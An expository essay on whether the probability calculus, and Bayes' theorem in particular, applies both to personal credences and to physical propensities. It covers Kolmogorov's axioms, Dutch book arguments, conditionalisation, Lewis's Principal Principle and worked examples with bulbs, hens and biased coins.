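# Personal Probability and Propensity: Does the Probability Calculus Apply to Both?

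## What are personal probability, propensity and the probability calculus?

Personal probability and propensity are two accounts of what a statement of probability is about. A personal probability, or credence, is the degree to which one person believes something. A doctor who is 80 per cent confident that a patient has measles has a personal probability of 0.8 for that diagnosis. A propensity is a physical tendency. A radium atom has a propensity of roughly 0.0004 to decay within a year, whether or not anyone has an opinion about it. Scientists and philosophers commonly apply the same mathematical rules, the probability calculus, to both. Whether propensities obey those rules is disputed. The dispute centres on Bayes' theorem, which converts the probability of an effect given its cause into the probability of the cause given its effect.

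Personal probability and propensity can have different values for the same event. Suppose someone knows that a coin has either two heads or two tails, but not which. Her personal probability that it will land heads may well be 1/2, while the coin's own tendency to land heads is either 0 or 1. Glimpsing one face would change her belief without changing the coin. Psillos and Stergiou (2024), in *Probability and Induction*, take this example from the philosopher Patrick Maher and use it to distinguish probabilities that depend on evidence from physical ones.

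### The rules

The Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov published the standard version of the calculus in 1933. It begins with a set of possible outcomes, such as the six faces of a die, and a family of events, each of which is a set of outcomes. "The die lands even" is the event that contains 2, 4 and 6. The family must contain the negation of every event in it, and the combination "A or B" of any two, so a single die already yields 64 events, counting the impossible event and the certain one. A function P assigns a number to each event and obeys three axioms:

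- Non-negativity: P(A) ≥ 0 for every event A.
- Total 1: the event that contains every possible outcome has probability 1.
- Additivity: if A and B cannot both happen, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

Kolmogorov also extended additivity to infinite series of mutually exclusive events. Some theorists reject the extension, but Bayes' theorem needs only the finite rule. The axioms barely constrain the initial probabilities. Infinitely many functions satisfy them for one die, and only one gives every face a probability of 1/6.

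Conditional probability enters by definition. The probability of A given B is the share of B's probability that belongs to cases where A happens too:

P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided P(B) is greater than 0.

With a fair die, the probability of a 2 given an even number is 1/6 divided by 1/2, which is 1/3. Multiplying both sides of the definition by P(B) yields the multiplication rule. Since "A and B" is the same event as "B and A", the rule also holds with the letters exchanged:

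P(A and B) = P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A).

Two theorems follow quickly. Event A happens either with B or without it, and never both, so additivity gives P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not-B). Rewriting each term by the multiplication rule produces the law of total probability:

P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not-B) × P(not-B).

For Bayes' theorem, take the two products in the multiplication rule, which are equal, and divide both by P(A):

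P(B given A) = P(A given B) × P(B) / P(A).

This derivation holds whether A comes before or after B, and whether A causes B or has nothing to do with it. If both events have positive probability, then the probability of A given B and the probability of B given A are both defined.

### A failed light bulb

The philosopher Wesley Salmon, in *Propensities* (1979), imagined a company with two light-bulb factories. Factory A is old, while factory B has newer equipment and makes more and better bulbs. The company guarantees that each bulb will last 1,500 hours, but one burns out sooner, and somebody asks how probable it is that this bulb came from B. Salmon gave no figures, so the ones here are illustrative. Of every 1,000 bulbs, A makes 300, of which 10 per cent fail early, and B makes 700, of which 2 per cent fail early.

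| Factory | Bulbs made | Fail early | Last 1,500 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 30 | 270 |
| B | 700 | 14 | 686 |
| Both | 1,000 | 44 | 956 |

Fourteen of the 44 failures came from B, so the probability that a failed bulb came from B is 14/44, or about 0.32. The theorems give the same result without counting bulbs. By the law of total probability, the probability of early failure is 0.10 × 0.3 + 0.02 × 0.7 = 0.044. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of B given failure is 0.02 × 0.7 / 0.044, again about 0.32. The probability of B was 0.7 before the failure was known, and it drops by more than half because bulbs from A fail five times as often.

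Psillos and Stergiou work through a similar case, in which three machines make 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 items a day, with fault rates of 4, 2 and 4 per cent. The machines therefore produce 40, 40 and 120 faulty items a day, so a faulty item has probability 0.2 of coming from the first machine, 0.2 from the second and 0.6 from the third. The first two probabilities are equal because the second machine makes twice as many items as the first at half the fault rate.

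These results are beyond dispute as statements about proportions in a day's output. But a proportion among 44 bulbs is not in itself anyone's belief about one bulb or a tendency in anything.

### Personal probability

Suppose an inspector draws a bulb at random from the thousand, knowing the figures in the table. If she matches her beliefs to the proportions, her credence that it came from B is 0.7, written Cr(B) = 0.7. She then learns only that the bulb failed early. Her new credence in B should be her old credence in B given failure, which is 0.32. Bayesians model learning this way and call the rule conditionalisation. A colleague who can read the factory stamp on the same bulb will have a credence in B of 1 or 0. Neither of them is mistaken, because they have different evidence.

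The idea that probability is degree of belief is old, but applying it required a way to measure belief. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who in 1926 described probability as "the logic of partial belief", tried to measure belief by how people act. So did the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who defined a person's probability for an event by the price at which they would either buy or sell a bet on it. If the inspector would as readily buy as sell, at 32 cents, a ticket that pays one euro if the bulb came from B, her probability for B is 0.32.

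Ramsey thought betting was a basically sound way to measure credence, but he saw that people may not care about small stakes and that the act of betting can change a person's opinion. He therefore worked from preferences in general. He began with a proposition that the person does not care about for its own sake, such as that a coin will land heads. If she prefers a holiday to a book but is indifferent between "holiday if heads, book if tails" and "book if heads, holiday if tails", her credence in heads is 1/2. Ramsey could then use this proposition to put numbers on how much she values various outcomes, and use those numbers to work out her other credences. Suppose she values the best outcome at 100 and the worst at 0. If she is indifferent between a sure thing that she values at 32 and a gamble that brings the best outcome if the bulb came from B and the worst if it did not, her credence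 that it came from B is 32/100.

The American statistician Leonard Savage built a full theory on this plan in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He laid down axioms for rational preference and proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy them acts as if guided by one particular probability function and a scale of values. Salmon credits Savage's book with most of the impetus behind modern personalism and treats Ramsey and de Finetti as forerunners.

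Ramsey and de Finetti argued that a rational person's degrees of belief obey the probability calculus, because someone whose betting prices break its rules will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. This claim is compatible with psychologists' finding that people's actual degrees of belief often break the rules.

### Propensity

Propensity theories treat probability as a property of a physical object, such as a coin, that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks about it. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had the main idea by 1910. He wrote that to say a die has probability one-third of landing on a number divisible by three is to say that it has a certain "would-be", a property much like a person's habit. A person has a habit even when nothing triggers it, and the habit shows itself fully only over many occasions. Peirce thought that a die would need an endless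 series of throws to show its "would-be" fully. *Four concepts of probability* (1981) also finds the propensity view in the work of the physicist Marian Smoluchowski and the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, and dates its emergence to around the First World War, when physicists were working out statistical mechanics. The philosopher Karl Popper made the view famous with a short paper on quantum theory in 1957 and a longer paper in 1959.

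Popper had earlier held a frequency theory, on which the probability of a six is the limit that the proportion of sixes approaches as a sequence of throws goes on. On this view a single throw has no probability of its own. Richard von Mises, the theory's strictest advocate, accepted this consequence and wrote that the phrase "probability of death", applied to one person, "has no meaning at all for us". Popper could not accept it because of quantum mechanics, in which physicists assign a particular radium atom a probability of 1/2 of decaying within 1,600 years, even though it will decay only once.

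Popper's 1957 argument, which Salmon quotes at length, concerns a loaded die that lands six in a quarter of all throws. Imagine a very long sequence of throws with this die that also includes one or two throws of a fair die. The fair throws belong to a sequence in which the frequency of six is 1/4, since one or two results cannot change the limit. Yet everyone would say that the probability of a six on those throws is not 1/4. A frequentist can reply that they really belong to another, perhaps imaginary, sequence that consists only of throws with the fair die. Popper thought this reply conceded his point, because the frequentist can choose the right sequence only by looking at how each throw is produced, including which die is used and how it is thrown. Popper called these the generating conditions and made probability a property of them. On his new view, a probability statement describes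 "certain properties of the experimental conditions, of the experimental set-up".

Popper disagreed with Peirce, who had placed the "would-be" in the die itself. A loaded die shows its bias when it tumbles across a table but not when a person sets it down by hand, so the tendency belongs to the die, the table and the manner of throwing together. In his 1959 paper, Popper compared propensities to Newtonian forces, which also depend on relations between things, and contrasted them with bare possibilities. For example, it is possible that an earthquake will destroy every house between the thirteenth parallels north and south tomorrow, but nobody can predict anything from that. In Popper's view, a probability is useful for prediction because it measures how strongly a possibility tends to be realised.

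Salmon, a frequentist, was not persuaded that Popper had refuted frequentism. Hans Reichenbach, another frequentist, had already considered a sequence in which somebody places the die six-up on the fourth throw. He imagined the whole sequence repeated endlessly and counted only the fourth throws, among which six has frequency 1. So frequentists can also take account of how a throw comes about. Popper, in turn, faces a version of the frequentists' old problem of choosing a sequence, because he must decide whether the propensity depends on the die alone or also on the dice cup, the height above the table and the exact spin. Salmon thought that both sides must include whatever makes a difference to the result.

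In one kind of case, it is more natural to think about the set-up than about sequences. Salmon described a die with a magnet inside, thrown on a table that hides an electromagnet. The electromagnet reverses between throws, so six comes up on 1/4 of the even-numbered throws and 1/12 of the odd-numbered ones. A second, stronger electromagnet switches on at every prime-numbered throw, and six comes up on only 1/96 of those. Two is the only even prime, so no other throw in the sequence shares the conditions of throw two, and no long-run frequency in the sequence gives the probability of a six on that throw. A propensity theorist would inspect the magnets. If the two fields reinforce each other on that throw, the propensity for six may be very high. Salmon replied that Reichenbach would inspect them too, and would then report the frequency of six in an imagined long series of throws under just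 those conditions. That seems right, although his answer would then rest mostly on the inspection.

### One trial or many

Rosenthal, in *Karl Popper's Propensity Interpretation of Probability*, finds that Popper gave two accounts of what a propensity tends to produce, and later philosophers have divided over them. On a long-run theory, a propensity is the tendency of repeatable conditions to produce, over many trials, a frequency close to the probability. Donald Gillies and Ian Hacking hold versions of this theory. On a single-case theory, a propensity is a tendency to produce a particular result on a particular occasion. Ronald Giere, James Fetzer and David Miller hold this view, as did Popper in his last work on the subject.

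Long-run and single-case theorists differ over what the number measures. For a long-run theorist, a set-up for throwing a fair die has an extremely strong tendency to yield threes about a sixth of the time, and 1/6 is the frequency it tends towards. For a single-case theorist, 1/6 is the strength of the set-up's weak tendency to yield a three on the next throw. In the bulb example, a long-run theorist ascribes to factory B a tendency to produce batches in which about 2 per cent of bulbs fail early. A single-case theorist can also say that a particular bulb, as it leaves B, has a tendency of 0.02 to fail early.

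Each version has an unresolved difficulty. Rosenthal objects that the long-run theory needs a guaranteed link between probability and frequency, and no such link exists. A fair coin has a 1/1,024 probability of landing heads ten times in a row, and the probability of getting only heads stays above zero for any finite number of tosses. We can say only that a fair coin will very probably land heads about half the time, and this "probably" needs its own interpretation. Single-case theorists avoid this circularity, but they have to explain why frequencies are evidence for tendencies that each belong to one occasion. Gillies complains that nobody can test claims about such tendencies, and calls them "metaphysical rather than scientific".

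D. H. Mellor, whose book *The Matter of Chance* (1971) prompted Salmon's article, held instead that a coin has a constant disposition to display, on every toss, a chance of 1/2 for heads and 1/2 for tails. He used "propensity" only for this disposition, which has no degrees, so in his usage chances are probabilities but propensities are not. Most other writers use "propensity" for the graded tendency, written here as Pr, which leaves them with the question of whether Pr behaves as a probability P.

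### What it takes to interpret the calculus

Kolmogorov's axioms constrain a function P without fixing what it measures, and to interpret the calculus is to give P a meaning. In a 1966 book, Salmon set out three criteria for a good interpretation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) takes as its starting point. The one that matters most for propensities is admissibility, which requires the axioms, and therefore all the theorems, to be true under the proposed meaning. Proportions in a batch of bulbs meet this criterion. They are never negative, they add up to 1, and the share of bulbs from A or B is the share from A plus the share from B. Bayes' theorem follows from the axioms and the ratio definition of conditional probability, so a meaning of P that makes the theorem false must also make either an axiom or the ratio definition false.

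A quantity can satisfy the axioms without being a kind of probability. Lengths do, in units that make the total length 1. Salmon therefore also required that the values be discoverable, at least in principle, and that the concept be useful as a guide in life and science. Philosophers sometimes accept an interpretation that violates the axioms. They still count the frequency theory as an interpretation of probability, even though limiting frequencies violate Kolmogorov's infinite version of additivity.

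Suppes (1974), in *Popper's Analysis of Probability in Quantum Mechanics*, complained that Popper had never shown that propensities obey the probability calculus. Suppes could state a theorem that leads from equally possible cases to a function obeying at least the finite axioms, and similar theorems for limiting frequencies and degrees of belief, but he could find none for propensities. He thought the comparison with forces made the problem worse, because Newtonian forces obey explicit laws, including one for adding them together, while Popper had offered no laws for propensities beyond those of the calculus itself. Suppes liked the idea of propensity but objected that it was not yet definite enough for anyone to prove anything about it.

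A propensity theorist may answer that propensities obey the calculus by definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a definition cannot show that anything in the world fits it, just as defining "witch" does not show that there are witches. The American philosopher Paul Humphreys, in *Probability, interpretations of* (1998), rejects the test itself. He argues that each so-called interpretation has its own subject matter, whose structure should determine which calculus suits it. If he is right, propensities could fail the test and still be real, but they would need different mathematics.

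Conditional probability is harder to apply to propensities than additivity is. It is easy to accept that a die's propensity to land on one or two is the sum of its propensities to land on each. But the ratio definition of conditional probability works in both directions, and a tendency seems to work in only one. Salmon, prompted by a private communication from Humphreys, considered a corpse. Given suitable statistics, Bayes' theorem might yield a probability of 3/4 that this person died of a shot through the head, but it would be strange to say that the corpse has a propensity of 3/4 to have had its skull perforated by a bullet. In *Some Considerations on Conditional Chances*, Humphreys discusses a person who may catch influenza from a carrier, and doubts whether there is such a thing as the person's propensity to have met the carrier, given that he later falls ill.

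The bulb example raises the same doubt. Salmon saw nothing wrong with talk of factory B's propensity to contribute to the company's output, or of its propensity to produce faulty bulbs, which are 0.7 and 0.02 respectively in the illustrative figures. He found it odd to speak of a failed bulb's propensity to have come from B, because burning out early is no part of what generated the bulb. A phrase can sound odd and still describe something real. But if propensities are probabilities, the ratio definition assigns this one a value of 0.32, which leaves open whether anything physical corresponds to it.

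## Why should personal probabilities obey the calculus?

The best-known answer is Ramsey and de Finetti's betting argument, usually called the Dutch book argument. A Dutch book is a set of bets on which one party loses money whatever happens. Ramsey mentioned the argument only in passing in 1926. De Finetti, who worked independently and published first, made it the foundation of his theory.

### Naming a price

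Suppose a bookmaker asks Anna to price a ticket that pays €1 if Roma win on Sunday. The bookmaker will set the size of the stake and decide whether she buys or sells only after she has named a price. She would name a low price if she knew she was buying and a high one if she knew she was selling. Gillies (2000), in *The subjective theory*, compares her to a stock dealer who must say what a share is worth without knowing whether the customer is buying or selling. If Anna answers 40 cents, her credence in a Roma win is 0.4. Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, adds that the bookmaker knows her prices but has no information about the world that she lacks. This condition is needed because anyone can lose to a better-informed opponent, and here the loss has to come from the prices alone.

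Now suppose Anna prices a ticket on a win at 40 cents, a ticket on a draw at 30 cents, and a ticket that pays €1 on either result at 60 cents. Additivity requires the last price to be 70 cents. The bookmaker sells her the two separate tickets and buys the combined one from her. The table gives her gains and losses in cents.

| Result | Win ticket, bought for 40 | Draw ticket, bought for 30 | "Win or draw" ticket, sold for 60 | Total |
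|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win | +60 | −30 | −40 | −10 |
| Draw | −40 | +70 | −40 | −10 |
| Defeat | −40 | −30 | +60 | −10 |

Anna loses 10 cents in every case because she has paid 70 cents for two tickets that together pay the same as the 60-cent ticket. If she had priced the combined ticket at 80 cents, the bookmaker would have reversed the trades and she would again have lost 10 cents.

The other two axioms are simpler. If Anna puts a price of minus 5 cents on a ticket, she is willing to pay someone 5 cents to take it, although it can never cost its holder anything. If she puts a price of 95 cents on a ticket for something certain, such as Roma either winning or not winning, she will sell it at that price and then have to pay out €1.

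John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved in 1955 that no Dutch book is possible against people who obey the calculus, at least with a finite number of bets. If one were possible, avoiding Dutch books would be a poor reason to obey it. Suppose Anna's prices for a win, a draw and a defeat are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the bookmaker chooses any stakes he likes. By her prices, each ticket is worth exactly what it costs, so his gains under the three outcomes, weighted by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, add up to zero. They therefore cannot all be positive. De Finetti called prices coherent when no Dutch book is possible against them, and the two theorems together show that prices are coherent if and only if they obey the calculus.

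### A bet with a refund

The argument for the multiplication rule uses another kind of bet. Anna keeps hens and is away for the night. She wonders whether a fox will get into the henhouse, which a camera will record, and whether a hen will be missing at breakfast. The bookmaker asks her to price a ticket on the fox. If a hen is missing, the ticket pays €1 if a fox got in and nothing otherwise. If no hen is missing, the bet is off and the buyer gets her money back. Anna's price for this ticket is her credence in the fox given a missing hen. Ramsey remarked that people often made such bets in the eighteenth century.

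Suppose she prices the conditional ticket at 60 cents, an ordinary €1 ticket on a missing hen at 50 cents, and a €1 ticket on "fox and missing hen" at 40 cents. By the multiplication rule, the last price should be 0.60 × 0.50, or 30 cents. The bookmaker has her buy the "fox and missing hen" ticket for 40 cents and sell the conditional ticket for 60. He also has her sell, for 30 cents, a ticket that pays 60 cents if a hen is missing.

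| What happens | "Fox and missing hen", bought for 40 | Conditional ticket, sold for 60 | 60-cent ticket on a missing hen, sold for 30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox, hen missing | +60 | −40 | −30 | −10 |
| No fox, hen missing | −40 | +60 | −30 | −10 |
| No hen missing | −40 | 0 | +30 | −10 |

Anna hands back the 60 cents she received for the conditional ticket whatever happens. If no hen is missing, she refunds it, and if one is missing, she pays it out on the smaller ticket. Her two sales therefore amount to selling, for 30 cents, the same ticket she just bought for 40. If she priced that ticket below 30 cents, she would be exposed to the reverse trades.

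Gillies points out that Kolmogorov obtained the multiplication rule from a definition of conditional probability. But the betting theory already defines conditional credence through a bet that is refunded if the condition fails, so the rule is a substantial claim that needs a proof. For that reason, Gillies prefers to treat the rule as an axiom.

Anna can also price a bet that a hen is missing, with the bet called off if no fox comes. Suppose her credence in the fox is 0.40 and she has corrected her price for "fox and missing hen" to 0.30. Her credence in a missing hen given the fox must then be 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. If her credence in a missing hen is 0.50, then by Bayes' theorem her credence in the fox given a missing hen must be 0.75 × 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.60.

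The fox visits before the hen goes missing and may be the cause, but this makes no difference to either bet. Gillies states the axioms for events that people believe, to some degree, "will occur, or have occurred". By breakfast the fox has either visited or not, but Anna can still be unsure which, and a missing hen gives her a reason to think it did. The conditional bet does not imply that the missing hen influenced the fox. A credence in a cause given its effect is therefore legitimate, as was the inspector's credence of 0.32 that the failed bulb came from factory B.

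### Hearing the news

Anna holds all these credences on the same evening, and Bayes' theorem relates them to one another. Next morning a neighbour counts the hens and tells her that one is missing. Conditionalisation requires her new credence in the fox to be 0.60, her old credence given a missing hen. If she moves to 0.50 instead, her new credences (1 for a missing hen, 0.50 for a fox and 0.50 for no fox) still obey the calculus, as her old ones did. The axioms constrain only the credences someone has at one time, as Ian Hacking pointed out in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967). Bayesians need a further assumption, which he called the dynamic assumption, to say how credences should change. The Dutch books described so far don't support this assumption, because Anna makes all the bets at once.

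David Lewis found a betting argument for conditionalisation, which Paul Teller published in 1973 with credit to him. Suppose Anna plans to move her credence in the fox to 0.50 if a hen is missing. In the evening, the bookmaker sells her the conditional ticket on the fox for 60 cents. He also sells her, for 5 cents, a ticket that pays 10 cents if a hen is missing, which is a fair price because her credence in that is 0.50. If no hen is missing, she gets her 60 cents back and loses the 5 cents. If one is missing, he buys the fox ticket back at her new price of 50 cents. She loses 10 cents on that ticket and gains 5 on the other, so she again loses 5 cents overall. The argument also works when credence rises too far. *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology* (Talbott 2008) gives an example in which the agent takes 50 cents for one bet, later pays 60 cents for another, makes 8 cents on a side bet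 and ends up losing 2 cents.

This argument is weaker than the one for the axioms. Bas van Fraassen objected that the bookmaker has no strategy against someone who has no plan and just changes her mind when the news comes. Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, answers that she is still open to a sure loss, because a bookmaker could offer the right bets by luck. That is true, but such luck hardly shows that her evening credences were flawed.

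The possible pieces of news must also be mutually exclusive, as J. Dmitri Gallow showed in 2019. Suppose the neighbour is bound to report either "a hen is missing" or "the gate is open", and both may be true. Whichever report Anna conditionalises on, her credence that both are true will rise (unless it was zero or she was already sure of the report). A bookmaker can buy a ticket from her in the evening that pays if both are true, then sell it back to her at a higher price in the morning, so she loses money by conditionalising.

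More generally, arguments of this type may prove too much. Van Fraassen used one to defend Reflection, the principle that a person's present credence in a claim, given that her future credence in it will be some number, should be that number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* reports a counterexample by William Talbott. Someone who ate spaghetti last night is almost sure of it today. In a year he will have forgotten, and since he eats spaghetti about one night in ten, his credence will be 0.1. He would be foolish to adopt 0.1 now, even though a bookmaker could exploit his refusal. So a sure loss from bets made at different times is not always a sign of irrationality. The counterexample threatens conditionalisation less than Reflection, because Anna's conflict is already there in the evening. She values a bet on the fox given a missing hen at 60 cents, and plans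 to value the same bet at 50 cents if a hen does turn out to be missing.

News is often uncertain, too. If the neighbour counts by torchlight, Anna may be only 0.8 confident that a hen is missing. Richard Jeffrey proposed in 1965 that in such cases people should average their old conditional credences, weighted by their new credence in each condition. Anna's old credence in a fox was 0.60 given a missing hen and 0.20 given no missing hen, so her new credence in a fox would be 0.60 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.2, or 0.52.

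### Do prices measure belief?

Hájek gives several cases in which a person's betting price differs from her credence. Someone who needs a dollar for the bus home may accept bad odds to try to win it. A person may also think it very unlikely that, if the CIA were spying on her, she would ever know. Yet suppose she is offered a bet that she will know the CIA is spying on her, which is called off if it isn't. She should pay a good deal for this bet, because once she learns that it stands, she knows she is being spied on. Wolfgang Schwarz gives a clear case of Ramsey's worry that betting can change a person's opinion: a bet that she will buy no bets today, which she would lose by buying it. Gillies, who thinks betting is a reasonable measure of belief in many cases, concedes that it cannot measure belief in a universal scientific law.

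Another problem is that the proof of additivity assumes that anyone who finds each bet acceptable will accept them all together. A man with four dollars who needs two for the bus may reasonably be happy to risk two dollars on either of two bets but not on both.

De Finetti knew that this assumption is strictly false but considered it a good enough approximation, since the proofs need at most three bets and the sums can be small. Ramsey instead replaced money with a measure of how much the person values each outcome. Gillies doubts that anyone can measure this, and finds no way of comparing an hour's swimming with an hour's reading. Hájek objects that the theorems that provide the measure start from rational preferences and already yield credences that obey the calculus, so the bets become unnecessary. This is a difficulty for the Dutch book argument but not for its conclusion, which would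 then rest on the axioms of preference.

In one of his last papers, de Finetti gave up betting as a measure and turned to scoring rules, which penalise credences for their distance from the truth. One such rule, the Brier score, squares the distance. If Anna has a credence of 0.6 that there is a fox and also 0.6 that there is no fox, her penalty is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whichever is true. With credences of 0.5 and 0.5, her penalty would have been 0.50 in either case. De Finetti proved that credences are open to this guaranteed improvement exactly when they are open to a Dutch book, so people who distrust bets can reach the same axioms through accuracy.

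### Is coherence enough?

Anna could avoid every loss described here by refusing to bet. She might even profit from her incoherence, since a bookmaker could reverse the trades in the first table and give her 10 cents whatever the result. Hájek, who named this the "Czech Book", replies that a sensible person also accepts bets that are better than fair. A coherent person can therefore have guaranteed gains too, for example by buying a guaranteed euro for 90 cents, but only an incoherent person is open to guaranteed losses on bets she finds acceptable.

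Ramsey's remarks suggest a better defence, which Brian Skyrms and Armendt have developed. On their reading, the loss only illustrates a fault that exists without any bookmaker. Anna values the same payments at 70 cents as two tickets but at 60 cents as one, which Armendt calls divided-mind inconsistency. This diagnosis fits failures of additivity well, though it still assumes that a person should value a package at the sum of its parts. It is less suited to some other failures. A person who is only 90 per cent sure of a complicated theorem violates the axiom that gives certainties probability 1, but she need not have valued the same thing in two different ways, and her caution may even be the sensible response to her evidence.

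Dutch book arguments also depend on what counts as a sure loss. A bet that water is not H₂O cannot win, but someone who knew no chemistry could reasonably make it. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) therefore requires a sure loss to occur in every world the bettor considers possible.

Even if incoherence is always a fault, coherence is a weak requirement. Someone with no evidence about whether there is a fox in the henhouse can give probability 0.99 to a fox and 0.01 to no fox and still be coherent. De Finetti used to have his students set prices on Italian football matches, and he invited the porter to join in. The porter, who knew the most about football, nearly always did best. The axioms would allow his prices, but also many much worse ones.

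### A lottery with infinitely many tickets

The Dutch books above support additivity for a finite number of events. Kolmogorov's extension to infinite series, countable additivity, is more contentious. De Finetti rejected it as a general rule because of a lottery with one ticket for every positive whole number. If every ticket has the same chance, that chance must be zero, since any positive number added to itself often enough exceeds 1. Countable additivity then implies that the chance that some ticket wins is also zero, although one is bound to win. Anyone who accepts countable additivity must therefore favour some tickets, giving nearly all the probability to a finite number of them. De Finetti thought that a purely formal axiom should not impose such a bias.

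De Finetti's position is open to a Dutch book. Someone who prices every ticket in an infinite lottery at zero will give them all away and then owe €1 to the holder of the winning number. De Finetti replied that this takes infinitely many bets, and that nobody has shown that an infinite collection of fair bets is fair. He defined coherence using only finite collections. A story by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne supports him. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and tells Eve that she may eat any finite number, but that she will be expelled from the Garden if she eats infinitely many. Each piece is worth eating, whatever else she eats, but she will be expelled if she eats them all.

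Howson argued in the posthumously published *Beyond finite additivity* (2024) that the lottery has a worse consequence, which the mathematician Lester Dubins had pointed out to de Finetti. Suppose a number will appear on a screen, and Anna gives credence 1/2 to each of two hypotheses about its source. Hypothesis A is that the source is de Finetti's lottery, and hypothesis B is that the number is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. If 3 appears, Bayes' theorem gives A a probability of (0 × 1/2) / (1/16) = 0. Every other number gives the same result. So Anna knows before she looks that she will become certain A is false, yet her credence in A is 1/2.

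De Finetti said that such results are "paradoxical only until we become accustomed to them". Howson considered this disingenuous and proposed a rule weaker than countable additivity: if each proposition in an infinite list has probability 1, so does the proposition that they are all true. In de Finetti's lottery, each ticket has probability 1 of losing, but they cannot all lose, so the rule excludes the lottery. It also excludes Anna's credence of 1/2 in A. Howson left open whether to adopt countable additivity. His rule is attractive because it gives probability 1 to whatever follows from premises that each have probability 1, although a follower of de Finetti will ask why that should hold for infinitely many premises.

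### Set-ups place no bets

The Dutch book argument is of little direct use to a propensity theorist, because it constrains the betting prices of someone who can lose money by them, and a physical set-up places no bets. If a device had a tendency of 0.4 to flash red, 0.3 to flash green and 0.6 to flash one or the other, though never both, it would be very odd, but no bookmaker could take money from it. Only a person who set her prices by those tendencies would lose money. This is why some philosophers try to show indirectly that objective chances obey the calculus, by arguing from the beliefs of people who know those chances.

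The gap between personal probability and propensity is widest for conditional probability. A refund clause gives Anna's 0.60 for a fox given a missing hen a definite meaning, and the multiplication rule follows from the bet's payments. Gillies holds that conditional probability is also a basic notion in the propensity theory. A theorist who agrees has to explain what physical fact constitutes a propensity for one event given another, and give a reason other than the threat of a loss to think that the multiplication rule holds for it in both directions.

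## How does Bayesian updating treat an unknown propensity?

A person who does not know a propensity can still have credences about it, just as she can about the mass of a planet. These credences obey the probability calculus for the same reasons as her other credences. She can therefore use Bayes' theorem to revise them as she observes outcomes of the set-up, even if propensities themselves do not obey the theorem. To do this, she needs only a rule that connects her opinion about the propensity with her expectations about the outcome.

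### From chance to credence

The best-known rule is David Lewis's. Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, used the word "chance" for a single-case propensity and called his rule the Principal Principle, because it seemed to him to "capture all we know about chance". In the simplest case, someone who is sure that a coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads at noon, and knows nothing else that matters, should have a credence of 0.5 in heads. The general form is:

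Cr(A given X and E) = x.

Here X is the proposition that the chance of A at a certain time is x, and E is any evidence that is compatible with X and "admissible" at that time. Cr stands for credences that a reasonable person could have before learning anything.

Lewis explained admissibility by example. Suppose someone learns that a coin to be tossed at noon has its weight off-centre, that it has landed heads in 86 of 100 tosses, and that thousands of tosses of similar coins gave about 90 per cent heads. If she is still sure that the chance of heads at noon is 50 per cent, her credence in heads should stay at 0.5. The evidence should have made her less sure of that chance, but it is admissible because it bears on the outcome only through the chance. If a reliable witness tells her in the afternoon that the coin landed heads, her credence should then be close to 1, even though she is still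 sure that the chance just before noon was 50 per cent. The witness's report is inadmissible because it bears on the outcome directly.

The boundary between admissible and inadmissible evidence is hard to draw in general, and Meacham (2005), in *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance*, complained that there was no agreement on where it lies. Wallmann and Hawthorne (2018), in *Admissibility Troubles for Bayesian Direct Inference Principles*, give a case in which evidence that looks admissible is not. John tells Maria that he will buy her dinner if, and only if, the next throw of two fair dice comes up seven, which has a chance of 1/6. Suppose she had been 90 per cent confident of a dinner whatever the dice did. If she conditionalises on "dinner if and only if seven", the remaining possibilities are a seven with dinner, which had a credence of 1/6 × 0.9 = 0.15, and no seven with no dinner,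 which had 5/6 × 0.1 = 0.083. Her credence in a seven rises from 1/6 to 0.15/0.233, or 0.64.

Hawthorne accepts that such a statement should override the chance. Wallmann thinks that in many such cases people should keep betting according to the chances, and concludes that the Bayesian account fails. The result looks less alarming if Maria conditionalises on everything she has learned, including that John made a promise. A promise made before the throw is no evidence about the dice, so her credence in a seven should stay at 1/6, and her credence in dinner should fall to match it.

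Someone who is unsure of the chance of an event should average the possible chances, weighting each by her credence in it. In Lewis's example, a person has credence 0.27 that the chance of heads is 50 per cent, 0.22 that it is 35 per cent, and 0.51 that it is 80 per cent. Her credence in heads should be 0.27 × 0.50 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.80 = 0.62. This calculation uses the law of total probability, with the Principal Principle giving her credence in heads conditional on each possible chance.

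### Laplace's coin

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked what we should expect from the first toss of a coin when we know it is biased but not which way. Salmon made the example specific by describing how such coins could be produced. One machine makes blank disks that tend to land with the same side up three times in four. A second machine randomly stamps heads on the favoured side of half the disks and tails on the favoured side of the rest. Each coin therefore has a propensity for heads of either 3/4 or 1/4.

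Someone takes a coin at random from the machine. Her credence in each bias is 1/2, so her credence in heads on the first toss is:

3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/2.

The coin lands heads. By Bayes' theorem, her credence that it favours heads should now be:

(3/4 × 1/2) / (1/2) = 3/4.

Her credence in a second head is then:

3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 5/8.

If the second toss is also heads, her credence that the coin favours heads rises to 9/10, and her credence that the third toss will be heads rises to 7/10. If the second toss is tails, both credences return to 1/2. Her credence in another head will never quite reach 3/4, however many heads she sees.

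The coin's propensity stayed the same throughout the tosses. It was either 1/4 or 3/4, and never 1/2, 5/8 or 0.7. The number 3/4 was both the propensity of one kind of coin and her credence, after one head, that she was holding a coin of that kind, but this is a coincidence. She reasoned from an effect to something that may have helped to cause it, and Bayes' theorem was the right tool for that. Using it does not require supposing that a coin lying heads-up on the table has a tendency to have been minted one way or the other.

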